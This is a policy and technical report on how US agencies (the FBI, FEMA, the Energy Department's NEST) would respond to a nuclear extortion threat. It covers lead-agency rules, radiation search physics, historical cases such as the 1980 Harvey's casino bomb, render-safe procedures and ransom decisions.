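Presidential Decision Directive 62, issued in May 1998, kept the same lead agencies and added a national coordinator at the White House to oversee counterterrorism policy across the government.

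President George W. Bush changed more. His Homeland Security Presidential Directive 5, of February 2003, told officials to treat crisis and consequence management as a single job. It made the secretary of the new Department of Homeland Security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents, but left criminal investigations with the attorney general. The secretary coordinates federal resources if any one of four conditions applies:

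1. A federal agency asks for the secretary's help.
2. State and local authorities are overwhelmed and ask for federal help.
3. More than one federal agency has become substantially involved.
4. The president tells the secretary to take over.

A credible nuclear threat would probably meet the third condition almost immediately, because the FBI would need the Energy Department's help. Two cabinet members would then have a claim to lead the response, even before a detonation.

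FEMA's 2023 plan, the *Nuclear/Radiological Incident Annex*, is the most detailed public attempt to sort this out. It replaced the 1996 radiological plan, a 2009 plan for improvised nuclear devices and an earlier version of the annex from 2016. The lead depends on what has happened:

| Situation | Lead agency |
|---|---|
| Accident at a licensed nuclear power plant | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
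| Accident with a nuclear weapon in military custody | Defense Department |
| Radioactive material that someone has lost or found by accident | Energy Department |
| American help to a foreign government | State Department |
| Rescue and recovery after any deliberate incident, including a dirty bomb or an improvised nuclear device | Homeland Security, through FEMA |
| Criminal investigation, and finding and disabling a device | Justice Department, through the FBI |

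The last two rows overlap in an extortion case. FEMA treats them as separate missions that can run at the same time, and accepts that one incident may have several lead agencies. An attack on a nuclear power plant would add another lead agency, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission remains the main federal authority inside the plant even if FEMA coordinates the federal response outside it.

### The position in late 2026

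Some of the most important rules are secret, including the 2021 presidential guidelines on responding to terrorist threats and National Security Memorandum 19, which President Joe Biden signed in March 2023. The memorandum covers both terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction and the security of nuclear and radioactive material worldwide. FEMA's plan, published two months later, cites the memorandum as an authority and still puts the FBI in charge of finding and disabling a device, so the memorandum probably did not change that rule.

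The Department of Energy issued its current order for NEST on 5 August 2026. The order cites the 2021 guidelines, a 2016 directive on counterterrorism policy and FEMA's 2023 plan, so the department evidently still works under them. It does not cite Biden's memorandum, but that is only weak evidence that President Trump has revoked the memorandum, because the order also omits Bush's 2003 directive, which FEMA's plan depends on.

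The Department of Homeland Security also has an office for countering weapons of mass destruction. FEMA lists it among the bodies that support a response, so breaking it up or moving it would affect preparations more than the chain of command.

NEST belongs to NNSA's Office of Counterterrorism and Counterproliferation, and a crisis group called the Nuclear Incident Team coordinates its operations. NEST depends on laboratory employees with other jobs, so the 2026 order requires managers to encourage staff to take part and to give them credit for it in their annual reviews. Contractors must be reachable at any hour. As far as possible, team members are also exempt from work stoppages when Congress fails to pass a budget.

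In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2023, two officials put NEST's annual budget at $260 million. That was about 30 times the 1986 figure, or roughly ten times after adjusting for inflation. Much of the increase came from NEST absorbing units that respond to weapon accidents and reactor emergencies. The officials, who were arguing that NEST is a bargain, noted that the Pentagon spends about as much on missile defence in a week.

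### One threat, hour by hour

Suppose a mayor's office receives an email at 9 a.m. on a Monday from someone who claims to have hidden a nuclear bomb in the city and demands $10 million by noon on Wednesday. The events and most of the times below are invented, but the division of authority comes from FEMA's plan and the readiness times come from the responders.

At 9 a.m. on Monday, the mayor's staff call the police, who call the FBI field office. The field office's coordinator for weapons of mass destruction helps start a threat credibility evaluation, in which agencies share what they know and discuss whether the field office needs help. Government policy is to treat any possible terrorist incident as a real one until the attorney general, acting through the FBI director, decides otherwise. This policy puts the FBI in the lead from the first phone call, but it doesn't require anyone to evacuate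 the city.

At **11 a.m.**, a regional radiological team is ready to leave. NNSA's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team (NEST)/Radiological Assistance Program (RAP) Overview Briefing* (2026) gives these teams two hours to get ready during the working day and four at other times, so the team would have had two more hours to get ready if the email had been sent at midnight. One NEST scientist described a four-hour timeline to Michigan Public, which suggests that NEST's aircraft could be in the air by about 1 p.m.

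**2 p.m.** The assessors find the letter technically sound, and a foreign government reports that some highly enriched uranium is missing. The FBI now considers the threat credible. It opens a joint operations center in the city, where its on-scene commander works with senior federal, state and local officials to set priorities. At headquarters it activates an interagency group, which brings in FEMA on the first day, but only as an adviser. A unit run by FEMA recommends whether people should shelter or leave, and how to prepare rescuers for an explosion.

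At 8 p.m., the mayor wants to evacuate the city. State and local governments normally make that decision, and the FBI can only advise. But federal agencies must coordinate what they tell the public with the White House, the secretary of homeland security and the attorney general, and in rare cases they may withhold information to protect an investigation. The mayor might have to decide without knowing about the missing uranium, which is the weakest point in this arrangement. Planners left local police out of the 1994 exercise Mirage Gold.

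At 3 a.m. on Tuesday, searchers detect neutrons coming from a metal box in a rented garage. Unless evidence shows otherwise, officials must assume that the device will work and that its owner intends to defend and use it. FBI bomb technicians take charge of the box, and NEST connects them to the weapons laboratories. More than a dozen large cities have FBI teams that NEST has trained and equipped for this. Other cities would have to wait for a team to arrive.

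If the technicians succeed, the garage is still a crime scene at 10 a.m. and the FBI is still in the lead. FEMA has no disaster to manage. Department of Energy officials take custody of the uranium, and one of the department's sites has to be ready to store it at short notice. Their senior representative can declare the garage and the land around it a national security area, which allows the department to protect secret material on private property.

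If the bomb explodes at 10 a.m., authority divides without any official having to announce a handover. FEMA leads the federal rescue and recovery effort. The president would probably declare a major disaster or an emergency under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, which releases money and help. A governor normally asks for specific assistance, but a law passed after Hurricane Katrina allows FEMA to send it without a request. State and local officials still decide who should shelter and who should leave.

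The FBI's on-scene commander keeps full authority to enforce the law, and the ruins become a federal crime scene. Saving lives comes before collecting evidence, so rescuers should not have to wait for investigators. But the FBI has to assume there may be a second bomb and would want NEST to look for it, while FEMA and the governor would want the same specialists to map the fallout. A group of senior federal and state officials would have to choose between the two requests.

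According to the plan published by FEMA, the Energy Department expects NEST to struggle after a few days to a week at full capacity unless other agencies give it substantial help. Officials could then have to decide whether the last rested crews should search for another bomb or find out which suburbs are safe.

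## Searching a city for a hidden device

In the invented example of the mayor's email, searchers detect neutrons from a box in a rented garage 13 hours after the FBI judges the threat credible. A real team would need a lot of luck or a tip about which garages to check. Radiation detectors work well at a few metres and badly at fifty, so advance information matters at least as much as equipment.

### What the detectors pick up

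Uranium, plutonium and the materials someone might put in a dirty bomb all give off radiation as their atoms decay. Most emit gamma rays, which resemble X-rays but usually carry more energy, and plutonium also emits neutrons. Search teams generally detect gamma rays with a large crystal of sodium iodide, which flashes when a ray strikes it, and neutrons with tubes of helium-3 gas. The brightness of each flash depends on the ray's energy. Each radioactive isotope has its own set of gamma-ray energies, so a plot of how many flashes occur at each brightness can often identify the material.

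Cities have other sources of radiation. Stone and brick contain traces of natural uranium, hospitals keep radioactive medicines, and patients carry them home in their bodies. *Emerging Technologies and Methods in Wide-Area Search for Nuclear Materials* (Sinclair and McCormack, 2026) includes a gamma-ray image of a patient treated with radioactive iodine, taken from tens of metres away while the patient sat in a vehicle.

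This everyday radiation, called background, varies from street to street. *Real-time, Adaptive Radiological Anomaly Detection and Isotope Identification Using Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (Jones, Bandstra and colleagues, 2025) attributes the variation to factors including building materials, the density of buildings and how much open sky surrounds the detector. A detector in a van may therefore register a jump in radiation when the van turns a corner, even if there is no bomb nearby.

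### Four minutes at 10 metres, 43 hours at 50

Gamma rays spread out in all directions, so the number that reach a detector falls with the square of the distance. For example, a source that adds 1,000 counts a second to a detector 1 metre away would add 10 at 10 metres and 0.4 at 50 metres. If the background is 1,000 counts a second, the searcher has to notice a very small increase.

Radioactive decay is random, so the background count fluctuates even when nothing nearby has changed. A longer measurement helps because the extra counts from a source build up faster than the fluctuations do. Rofors, Abgrall and colleagues (2024), in *Simulations of Sparse Static Detector Networks for City-Scale Radiological/Nuclear Detection*, use the standard measure:

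signal-to-noise ratio = source counts ÷ √(source counts + background counts)

Physicists call a ratio of five "five sigma". Chance alone produces an excess that large only about once in 3.5 million measurements. If the source adds *S* counts a second to a background of *B*, the time *t* needed to reach five sigma is

*t* = 25(*S* + *B*) ÷ *S*²

This gives about 250 seconds at 10 metres (25 × 1,010 ÷ 100) and about 156,000 seconds, or 43 hours, at 50 metres (25 × 1,000.4 ÷ 0.16).

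| Distance | Extra counts per second | Time to reach five sigma |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1,000 | 0.05 seconds |
| 10 metres | 10 | about 4 minutes |
| 20 metres | 2.5 | about 67 minutes |
| 50 metres | 0.4 | about 43 hours |

Once the source is faint compared with the background, doubling the distance multiplies the time by 16. A detector 16 times as large would keep the time the same, which is why vans and aircraft carry large crystals, but each further doubling would require another 16-fold increase in size. Even 43 hours would be enough only if the background stayed constant throughout to within a small fraction of 0.4 counts in 1,000. Rain alone can change it by more than that, because it washes radon's radioactive decay products out of the air.

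In the same source, Rofors and colleagues modelled an area of downtown Chicago six kilometres square. Searchers would have to make at least 115,000 stops of about four minutes each to bring a detector within 10 metres of every point on the ground. This would take 11 months with one detector and more than three days with a hundred, even if searchers skipped upper floors and spent no time on travel. The extortionist in the example allowed only 51 hours. By contrast, one detector could cover a block 100 metres square in a little over two hours.

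Searchers therefore need intelligence to narrow the area first. A witness, a rental agreement or a phone record that points to one block helps more than thousands of extra detectors. Scientists and officials at a Royal Society workshop likewise considered sharing good intelligence central to every layer of nuclear defence. In 1986 an international task force, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, warned that NEST would face "a virtually impossible task" if it had to find a weapon hidden in a city.

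### On foot, by road and from the air

Search teams carry sensors in backpacks and mount them on vehicles and helicopters. Vans cover more ground than searchers on foot but have to stay on the road, while walkers can go indoors and get close. Backpacks have replaced the briefcase detectors of the early years, and according to Tilden and Boyd in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a searcher today looks like any other pedestrian with a phone.

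Aircraft cover the most ground, but from farther away. They work best over large, empty areas, such as the part of northern Canada where the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered pieces of its reactor in January 1978. NEST was flying its first search pattern 22 hours after Canada asked for help, and searchers found the first fragment two days after the crash. They also used computer models of the satellite's re-entry and wind records to decide where to look.

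Measuring radiation from a greater height blurs the map as well as weakening the signal. In a 2012 Canadian trial, a helicopter crew flying 15 metres above the ground mapped the fallout from a test device and measured a contaminated patch more than 100 metres wide. When Sinclair and McCormack corrected the map for altitude, the estimated width fell to between 30 and 40 metres, and the estimated peak contamination more than doubled. The original map could show officials which area was contaminated, but it was not precise enough to send a technician to the right spot.

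An aerial survey of a city's normal background radiation can make a later search on the ground much easier. If the city receives a threat, a second flight can show what has changed, and investigators can start there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined these surveys in *Combating Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). The New York police requested one in 2005, at a cost of about $800,000. It found more than 80 places with radioactive sources that needed a closer look, including an old industrial site contaminated with radium, which the city closed.

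New York was then the only major American city with such a survey. The Energy Department had few helicopters and wanted to keep them free for emergencies. It thought the surveys were a job for the Department of Homeland Security, which replied that it lacked the expertise. Neither department planned any more surveys. After the audit, officials held training on the surveys in New York, Washington and Los Angeles in 2008, according to GAO. NEST now often flies a grid pattern at 150 feet over a host city in the weeks before a major event.

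The auditors also worried that the search aircraft might be too lightly protected. The only planes and helicopters that could readily help find a device were at two laboratories, on Air Force bases in Nevada and Maryland, and the Energy Department gave both buildings the lowest level of protection its rules allowed. The department disagreed with the auditors' concern. Three years earlier, its inspector general had warned that aircraft were sometimes unavailable for missions, according to HeraldNet's *Problems hamper officials' search for 'dirty bombs'* (2004). By 2023, NEST had two helicopters and three planes for measuring radiation across the whole country.

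### Union Oil, 1975

The young search team made one of its first real deployments in response to the Union Oil letter of 3 November 1975, signed "Fision". According to the letter, the bomb was on company property around Los Angeles. This made the search manageable because the team had a list of addresses to check and an owner who could let them in.

About 40 NEST members searched for three days. They carried detection kits in ordinary-looking briefcases through the company's offices, found no device, and concluded that the threat was a hoax.

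Reed considers the deployment useful mainly for establishing procedures. It was a fairly easy test. If the letter had said only that the bomb was somewhere in Los Angeles, the same 40 people could have searched only a tiny part of the city in the three days, and finding nothing would have been almost no evidence of a hoax.

### Radiant Angel, New York, from 2001

NEST had much less information in October 2001, when the CIA received the report that terrorists might be taking a Soviet nuclear weapon to New York. The operation to find it, code-named Radiant Angel, began as a round-the-clock search by the FBI and NEST.

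The teams drove inconspicuous vehicles called K-Vans, most of which carried both sodium iodide and helium-3 detectors. If a reading exceeded a set threshold, the searchers called in another van with a germanium detector, which measures gamma-ray energies much more precisely. Its crew sent the measurements to the national laboratories, where specialists identified the source. The search could therefore continue while a few experts, who could be thousands of kilometres away, dealt with the unusual readings.

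Nobody had an address, so "targeteers" compiled a list of places to search. One of them, Stephen Musolino of Brookhaven National Laboratory, described searching the internet for likely places and relying on intuition. Warehouses, shipping companies and self-storage sites were obvious candidates. The list eventually passed 900 targets across much of the city. When the vans reached the end of the list, they started again.

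The searchers had to repeat the search because someone could deliver a bomb to a warehouse the day after a van had passed it and found nothing. The operation shrank over time but lasted almost four years, and no reading gave the searchers serious cause for concern. The weapon most likely never existed, but the search alone could not prove that because the searchers relied on educated guesses about where to look.

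### Searching without being noticed

Energy Department teams search in secret. Darwin Morgan, a department spokesman, told HeraldNet that a bomber who learned of the search might set off the device.

The argument for secrecy is weaker in an extortion case, since anyone who sends a nuclear threat to the authorities should expect them to look for the bomb. Secrecy also slows the search, because a team that cannot say what it is looking for will find it harder to close a street, get keys from a building manager or ask residents about an unfamiliar crate. In the textbook example, moving from the street 50 metres away to a corridor 10 metres away cuts the measurement time from 43 hours to four minutes, so a caretaker who lets the team in could save more time than a better detector.

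Secret searches also raise legal questions. *U.S. Nuclear Detection and Counterterrorism, 1998-2009* (Richelson 2009) reports that NEST checked selected Muslim sites for radiation after the September 11 attacks. According to press accounts reproduced by SourceWatch, investigators went onto private property without warrants, and some participants were threatened with losing their jobs when they questioned whether this was legal. Federal officials maintained that such monitoring needed no warrant, but some legal scholars disagreed.

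In late December 2003, with the United States on high alert, the government sent scientists with detectors in briefcases and golf bags to look for dirty bombs in several cities. HeraldNet lists Washington, New York, Las Vegas and Los Angeles, and CBS News' *U.S. Sends Out 'Dirty Bomb' Patrol* adds Baltimore. Officials had no specific intelligence about a dirty bomb, according to Military.com's *no intel for dirty bomb threat* (2004).

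The searchers' only alarm came from a storage facility in Las Vegas, where a homeless man had found a cigar-sized radium capsule, made for treating cancer, and had kept it in his pillow for three years. The equipment had worked, and the search probably spared the man further radiation exposure. But Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called such searches "probably largely a waste of money" without good intelligence about a specific plot.

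### Too many alarms

Searchers can make a detector more sensitive by setting it to alarm at a smaller excess over background radiation, but it will then give more false alarms. Rofors and colleagues suggest that one false alarm every eight hours is tolerable. In their simulations, this rate corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 2.5, half the five-sigma standard. Halving the required ratio cuts the time needed to detect the textbook source to a quarter, or about a minute at 10 metres.

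One false alarm per shift becomes a problem when many people search at once. Forty detectors, each giving one false alarm every eight hours, would produce five an hour, or 120 a day, and the germanium van would have to visit them all. To keep the total for just ten detectors to one every eight hours, each could give only one every 80 hours. Operators would have to raise the alarm threshold on every detector, which would then miss more of the faint signals.

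These calculations cover only alarms caused by chance. The team also has to investigate real radiation sources with innocent explanations, such as medical patients and New York's 80 sites. A background survey can account for many of the fixed sources, but not for patients, who move around.

Better software can reduce the first problem. Jones and colleagues developed a program that treats each reading as a mix of a few typical background patterns and raises an alarm if adding the pattern of a known radioactive material fits the reading much better. Every ten minutes, it updates the background patterns using the past hour's readings, except those taken around an alarm. In tests with simulated and real data, it detected sources at least as well as older methods and worked better when the surroundings changed.

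### The container from Sri Lanka, 2005

In late 2005 a radiation monitor at a port in Sri Lanka flagged a shipping container. The United States had installed such monitors at many large ports after 2001. The reading could have come from a plutonium weapon or from a commercial neutron source made of americium and beryllium. Before anyone could work out which, the container left on one of as many as six ships.

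Officials suspected a container of scrap metal bound for Mumbai. Indian authorities said they had inspected it and found nothing, so the Americans had to consider the other ships, two of them bound for New York. A task force of the National Security Council took charge, and satellites helped locate the ships at sea. One NEST team boarded a ship before it reached Hamburg. Two others met the New York ships off the East Coast, and the Coast Guard did not tell the crews why.

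The searchers found nothing, which did not reassure David Hoagland, who coordinated the searches. "That meant the source was still out there," he recalled. American officials had doubted the Indian result from the start and persuaded Mumbai authorities to look again with more suitable equipment. This time inspectors found a disused americium-beryllium source in the scrap.

Tilden and Boyd count the episode as evidence that the system essentially worked. The NEST teams reached the ships, and the inspectors in Mumbai eventually found the source. But the first inspection had wrongly cleared the container that held it, and three teams went to sea because of that mistake. If officials had believed the inspectors and the source had been a weapon, they would have stopped looking where the weapon was.

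### When can the searchers go home?

How much a search that finds nothing should reassure officials depends on how likely it was to find a bomb if there was one. Suppose officials put the probability that a threat is real at 6 per cent before they search. Finding nothing lowers that probability to about 0.3 per cent if the search had a 95 per cent chance of finding the device, but only to about 3 per cent if it had a 50 per cent chance.

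To estimate that chance, officials need to know how well the team searched each place, not just where it went. Bandstra, Hellfeld and colleagues (*Mapping the Minimum Detectable Activities of Gamma-Ray Sources in a 3-D Scene*, 2022) developed a way to calculate this almost as the search happens. For each point in a room or street, their program calculates the weakest source that the detector would have had a 95 per cent chance of detecting, given how close it came and how long it stayed. Searchers can then see which places they searched poorly and go back.

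The researchers tried the method with a handheld detector in a small building. It detected caesium sources of different strengths and found nothing when no source was present. The method assumes constant background radiation, which is reasonable in a small building but harder to justify for a van driving across a city.

Even with a good map, officials have to decide how weak a source to look for. They also have to keep watching places they have already cleared, as the Radiant Angel teams did.

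### Finding the direction

Most search detectors can't show where radiation comes from. A weak source beside the road and a strong one farther away may produce the same reading in a passing van. *Gamma Imagers for Nuclear Security and Nuclear Forensics* (2026) describes this as a common limitation of instruments that are otherwise good at detecting, measuring and identifying radioactive material.

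Sinclair and McCormack's team at Natural Resources Canada built a drone detector from eight crystals that partly block one another's view, so the differences between their counts show the direction of the source. In one test, the drone flew out and back over a field with two equally strong caesium sources. From the counts alone, there seemed to be one strong source and perhaps a weak one elsewhere. The researchers then looked for the pattern of sources that best fit the data from the whole flight, and traced most of the radiation to two small patches of ground. They also calculated how uncertain the result was for ground the drone had not flown over, so that officials would not mistake an unsearched area for a clear one.

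Another new detector picks up both gamma rays and neutrons. *Demonstration of a new CLLBC-based gamma- and neutron-sensitive free-moving omnidirectional imaging detector* (2025) describes a test in which a pilot flew the detector on a small drone over a field where a van held a plutonium substitute and a car about 50 metres away held a caesium source. The detector traced the neutrons to the back of the van and ruled out the two cars parked beside the one with the caesium. These results are impressive for such small aircraft, but they come from open fields, and a city has many more floors, walls and parked cars to search.

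Permanent detectors could collect readings before a threat arrives. Rofors and colleagues simulated up to 200 of them at Chicago intersections, with 9,000 vehicles carrying caesium sources past them. The network performed better when a computer combined readings from several detectors than when each was used alone, and better still when cameras could match the same car at different intersections. The network is designed to detect moving sources, and an extortionist's device may already be in place. But if the city kept the readings, investigators could search the previous week's data for a suspicious vehicle and trace it to a neighbourhood, where teams with backpack detectors could begin their search.

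## Disabling a device once it is found

As far as the public record shows, no American team has had to disable a real improvised nuclear device. In the nearest precedent, an extortionist left a conventional bomb in a Nevada casino in 1980, and the attempt to disable it set it off.

### Harvey's casino, August 1980

Early on 26 August 1980, men in white jumpsuits wheeled a large metal box into Harvey's Resort Hotel in Stateline, Nevada, near Lake Tahoe. According to the FBI, they were pretending to deliver an IBM copying machine. The box held nearly 1,000 pounds of dynamite, and the men left it on the second floor. It was just before Labor Day, and about 600 people were staying at the hotel. Counter-IED Report's *Blast from the past* notes that casinos in the area had received bomb threats before, and that investigators almost always found a fake device or nothing.

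In a note left with the box, headed as a "stern warning" to the management and the bomb squad, the extortionist demanded $3 million in cash. He wrote, "This bomb can never be dismantled or disarmed without causing an explosion," and added that even its creator could not do it. He promised instructions for moving the box safely in return for the money. Even if the casino had paid and he had kept his word, someone would still have had to take half a ton of live dynamite out of a hotel and dispose of it elsewhere.

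The FBI tried to deliver a ransom by helicopter, but the pilot and the extortionist failed to meet, and no ransom was paid. The military news site Task & Purpose describes disarming the bomb as a third option, besides paying the ransom or letting the bomb explode.

Bomb technicians from the FBI, the military and NEST studied the box for more than 30 hours, partly with X-rays. Tilden and Boyd, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, call it easily the most complex home-made bomb anyone had encountered in the United States. The technicians decided to use a small explosive charge, which they hoped would disable the bomb before it could go off. They evacuated the casino and the surrounding buildings first.

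A crowd gathered behind the barricades. The local journalist Penrose describes spectators in "I Was Bombed at Harvey's" T-shirts and bookmakers taking bets on the result. The team fired the charge at 3:46 p.m. on 27 August, and the dynamite exploded. The blast blew a hole five storeys high in the hotel and damaged Harrah's casino next door, but nobody was hurt.

The culprit was John Birges, a Hungarian immigrant who had flown for the German air force in the Second World War and later claimed to have lost $750,000 at Harvey's. The search for him took nearly a year, according to Clifton of the Reno Gazette-Journal, and the police trade article *How to Catch a Criminal* credits a tipster's call with exposing the plot. Birges died in prison in 1996. In the Orlando and Wilmington cases, detectives caught the extortionist quickly enough to end the danger, but investigators in the Harvey's case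 found Birges almost a year too late to use what he knew about the bomb.

### Why a dynamite bomb changed a nuclear team

NEST's leaders saw that someone could protect a home-made nuclear device in the same way. Jack Doyle, an early technical director of the team, expected that terrorists clever enough to build a nuclear bomb would also be clever enough to protect it. According to Tilden and Boyd, nobody had seriously considered encountering such a bomb in the United States until then. The failure at Harvey's suggested that responders could not have disarmed one.

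The evacuation saved everyone at Harvey's, but evacuating the area around a nuclear bomb would be much harder. A 10-kiloton device would release roughly 22,000 times as much energy as Birges's dynamite. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of its energy, so that distance would be about 28 times as great. If 300 metres was a safe distance from the dynamite, people would have to be more than 8 kilometres from the nuclear device, and farther downwind because of fallout.

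Reed reports that the government widened NEST's mission after the bombing to include sophisticated conventional bombs. NEST also acquired better equipment for looking inside a device and more precise ways of disabling one. The wider mission gave the team useful practice, because sophisticated conventional bombs, though rare, are more common than nuclear ones.

### The order of work

NNSA's archived *Operations* page defines "render safe" as gaining access to a device that could produce a nuclear explosion, diagnosing and disabling it, then disposing of the parts safely. Police first have to clear and guard the site.

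The first federal specialists to arrive may be one of the Energy Department's regional Radiological Assistance Program teams. The whole programme has about 305 members, according to NNSA, including about 25 laboratory staff in each region. The team helps identify the object, which could be a nuclear device, a dirty bomb, a stolen medical source or a harmless fake. Laboratory specialists are on call at all hours to interpret the team's measurements. If they agree that the object is worrying, the department sends a Joint Technical Operations Team, made up of laboratory scientists and bomb disposal technicians.

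An accident three weeks after the Harvey's explosion shows why diagnosis comes before action. On 19 September 1980 a missile exploded in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, and threw its nine-megaton warhead into a ditch. Military bomb disposal technicians had put a chain around the warhead and planned to pull it out. Scientists from the Accident Response Group, which is now part of NEST, wanted to X-ray it first, and the technicians' commander said the "eggheads" should "get out of the way and let us go to work". The scientists insisted, and their X-rays confirmed that the warhead was safe to move. The chain would probably have worked, but the commander could not have known that before the X-rays.

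At Damascus the scientists were beside the weapon, but in most cases the team in the field would depend on reachback, which is remote advice from experts. In NEST's early years a team could attach a slow fax machine to a pay phone and send a drawing of the device to an Energy Department office in Maryland, which passed it on to the laboratories. Teams now send images directly over classified networks, and the Department of Energy's 2026 order for NEST requires communications equipment that works anywhere in the world.

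The scientists and technicians then have to choose between delaying the device, disabling it and destroying it. Delaying it gives better-equipped specialists time to arrive. Disabling it leaves most of the device intact, which is best for finding out where the material came from. Destroying it can mean blowing it apart with explosives. At Harvey's any explosion was a failure, but with a nuclear device the technicians might accept a small conventional explosion, and the contamination it would cause, to prevent a nuclear one.

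Before trying to disable a device, responders prepare to contain radioactive material. They can put up a foam-filled tent around the device to catch debris, which they first did in a 1984 exercise. The tent could keep a conventional explosion from contaminating a neighbourhood, but it would be useless against a nuclear explosion.

If the attempt to disable the device succeeds, NNSA has another team ready to take it apart safely and work with the FBI to gather evidence from it.

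### Act now or study longer?

Technicians may trigger a device if they act before they understand it. If they wait, the extortionist may set it off, or it may go off by accident. They also cannot be sure that the deadline in the extortion letter is real.

A simple model shows how the two risks combine. Let *f* be the probability that an attempt to disable the device sets it off, *h* the probability that it goes off by itself in any given hour, and *t* the number of hours the team waits. The total risk of an explosion is

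1 − (1 − *h*)^*t* × (1 − *f*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the extortionist's deadline is 12 hours away. Trying to disable the device now has a 40 per cent chance of setting it off. Further study would reduce that chance to 15 per cent after six hours and 10 per cent after eleven.

| When the team acts | Total risk if *h* is 1 per cent | If *h* is 3 per cent | If *h* is 10 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
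| At once | 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 40 per cent |
| After 6 hours | 20 per cent | 29 per cent | 55 per cent |
| After 11 hours | 19 per cent | 36 per cent | 72 per cent |

If the device is fairly stable, the team should spend most of the available time studying it. If the risk of detonation is 3 per cent an hour, the team should act about halfway through, because studying the device for the last five hours would add more risk than it would remove. At 10 per cent an hour, the team should act at once, even though it understands the device poorly.

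An evacuation strengthens the case for waiting. If half the people in danger could leave at a steady rate over the first six hours, waiting six hours would lead to about as many expected deaths as acting at once, even with a 10 per cent chance of detonation each hour. At Harvey's, the long delay gave the authorities time to get everyone out, though it did not save the building.

In practice nobody would know these probabilities accurately. The scientists could make an informed estimate of *f* from images of the device. Estimating *h* partly involves judging the extortionist's intentions, so the technicians would need help from the FBI's investigators and the negotiators. The NEST director can set aside the department's rules in an emergency, which removes one cause of delay.

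### Bringing the team closer to the bomb

For many years, the people who could disable a nuclear device had to fly to it. If a device had a 3 per cent chance of going off each hour, it would have a 17 per cent chance of going off during a six-hour journey. American officials called the travel delay the "time-distance" problem and considered basing one team on each coast.

In 2005 officials chose to place equipment and teams in several cities. This was made possible by new technology designed to delay a device until specialists could get there, a step known as stabilisation. The teams also had better diagnostic equipment, so the laboratories could start studying the device while the specialists were still travelling.

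In the model, stabilising the device lowers *h*, the hourly risk. If it cut *h* from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the team could wait more safely, and the lowest total risk would fall from 40 per cent to about 19 per cent. But the model leaves out the risk of approaching the device to stabilise it. Little is publicly known about how large that risk is or how long a device can be delayed.

In 2018, under an initiative called Capability Forward, NEST began to train and equip regional FBI teams to disable a nuclear device themselves, with live advice from the laboratories. According to NNSA's *Prevent, Counter, and Respond* (2024), a report to Congress, 14 cities have this capability.

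The initiative gives up some expertise to save time. A regional bomb technician works mostly on ordinary explosives and cannot know as much about nuclear devices as a weapons designer, so the arrangement depends on reachback to the laboratories. If the connection failed or the laboratories disagreed, the technician could be left without reliable advice on a device that only a few people in the country understood. Still, a less expert team that arrives in one hour may well be a better choice than the best team arriving in six, especially if the device is unstable.

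### How ready the teams are

There is little public evidence on how well the new system works. NNSA's report to Congress lists 127 exercises, 79 planned operations and 19 unplanned ones among its recent accomplishments. Many of these probably involved security at public events or lost radioactive sources, and the report does not give their results. NEST, the FBI and the military also test themselves on mock devices whose design they do not know in advance, often with foreign teams. The government has not published a success rate for those tests, which would be much more informative than the number of exercises.

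The response times are equally hard to check, because the 2026 order requires NEST to meet times agreed between the agencies but does not give them in hours. The order also requires NNSA to help validate the tools responders use on a device, so that NEST can have "high confidence" in the actions it recommends.

The Department of Energy's April 2026 budget request to Congress, *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, includes plans to extend Capability Forward training to all FBI field offices through a standard curriculum. This should help the first technicians to reach a device avoid mistakes, but training alone would not give each office the equipment that the 14 cities have.

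According to the request, NEST also put off some of its training in the 2026 fiscal year, when its funding fell from $282 million to $268 million, and the department needed to "restore" the replacement of its equipment. That year the team supported World Cup events in 11 American cities on top of its regular work, according to the Department of Energy. The admission that training was delayed is probably reliable, because although a department asking for money has a reason to emphasise shortages, it also has a reason not to advertise that its emergency team is behind.

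For the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026, the department asked for $321 million for NEST, an increase of 20 per cent. It wants the national and regional FBI teams to use the same equipment, which should make it easier for one to take over from the other. It also asked for separate funds to finish the first part of a training and operations centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where NEST plans to bring together the experts who advise its field teams. The department plans for NEST to return to full readiness around the end of March 2027.

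## Answering the demand: payment, delay and public warning

While searchers look for the device and technicians study it, officials have to decide how to answer the extortionist. They can pay, pretend to pay, negotiate, refuse, evacuate the area or tell the public, or combine several of these. At Harvey's casino, the FBI tried to deliver a ransom while the authorities evacuated the hotel. Whatever officials choose, they have to guess what the extortionist wants and will do next.

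| Answer | What officials gain | What they risk | What they assume about the extortionist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Possibly the bomb's location or instructions for making it safe | Losing the money, keeping the bomb and encouraging imitators | Wants money and keeps promises |
| Pretend to pay | A chance to make an arrest at the drop | Retaliation if the extortionist spots the trick | Will come for the money and has no accomplice ready to set off the bomb |
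| Negotiate | Time to search, and more messages to study | Revealing that they take the threat seriously | Prefers a deal to an explosion |
| Refuse | No reward for imitators | An explosion, if the threat is real | Is bluffing, or is reluctant to kill |
| Evacuate | Fewer people near the bomb | Deaths during the evacuation, or an early detonation | Told the truth about the place and will let people leave |
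| Tell the public | People can take shelter or report something suspicious | Unplanned flight and copycat threats | Will not set off the bomb because the news is out |

Each payment to a nuclear extortionist would have encouraged the imitators that Jenkins warned about, leading to more threats. Without that increase, paying $200,000, the sum demanded in Boston, for each of the 350 or so threats in Reed's count would have cost the government $70 million, far less than the damage from one nuclear explosion. Payment also leaves the bomb in place, and an extortionist who already has the money has less reason to help remove it.

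### Why the FBI leaves fake money

An extortionist can hide a bomb weeks in advance and mail a letter from anywhere, but has to collect cash at a particular place, where the police can be waiting. FBI agents at Harvey's knew that the money drop was the weak point of any extortion, according to The Atavist Magazine. The extortionist seems to have known this too, since he demanded a helicopter with a lone, unarmed pilot, who had to follow a highway into the mountains and look for a strobe light.

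In *Kidnapping for Ransom*, retired FBI agent Stejskal (2017) describes watching a ransom drop in Detroit in February 1980, after kidnappers took a bank manager's eight-year-old son. The FBI and police put a package behind a shop containing $50,000 and a radio transmitter whose tone would speed up if anyone moved it. Stejskal watched through a one-way window in a van, which the driver had parked and left so that it would look empty. After many such cases, he considered kidnapping for ransom a lousy way to make money.

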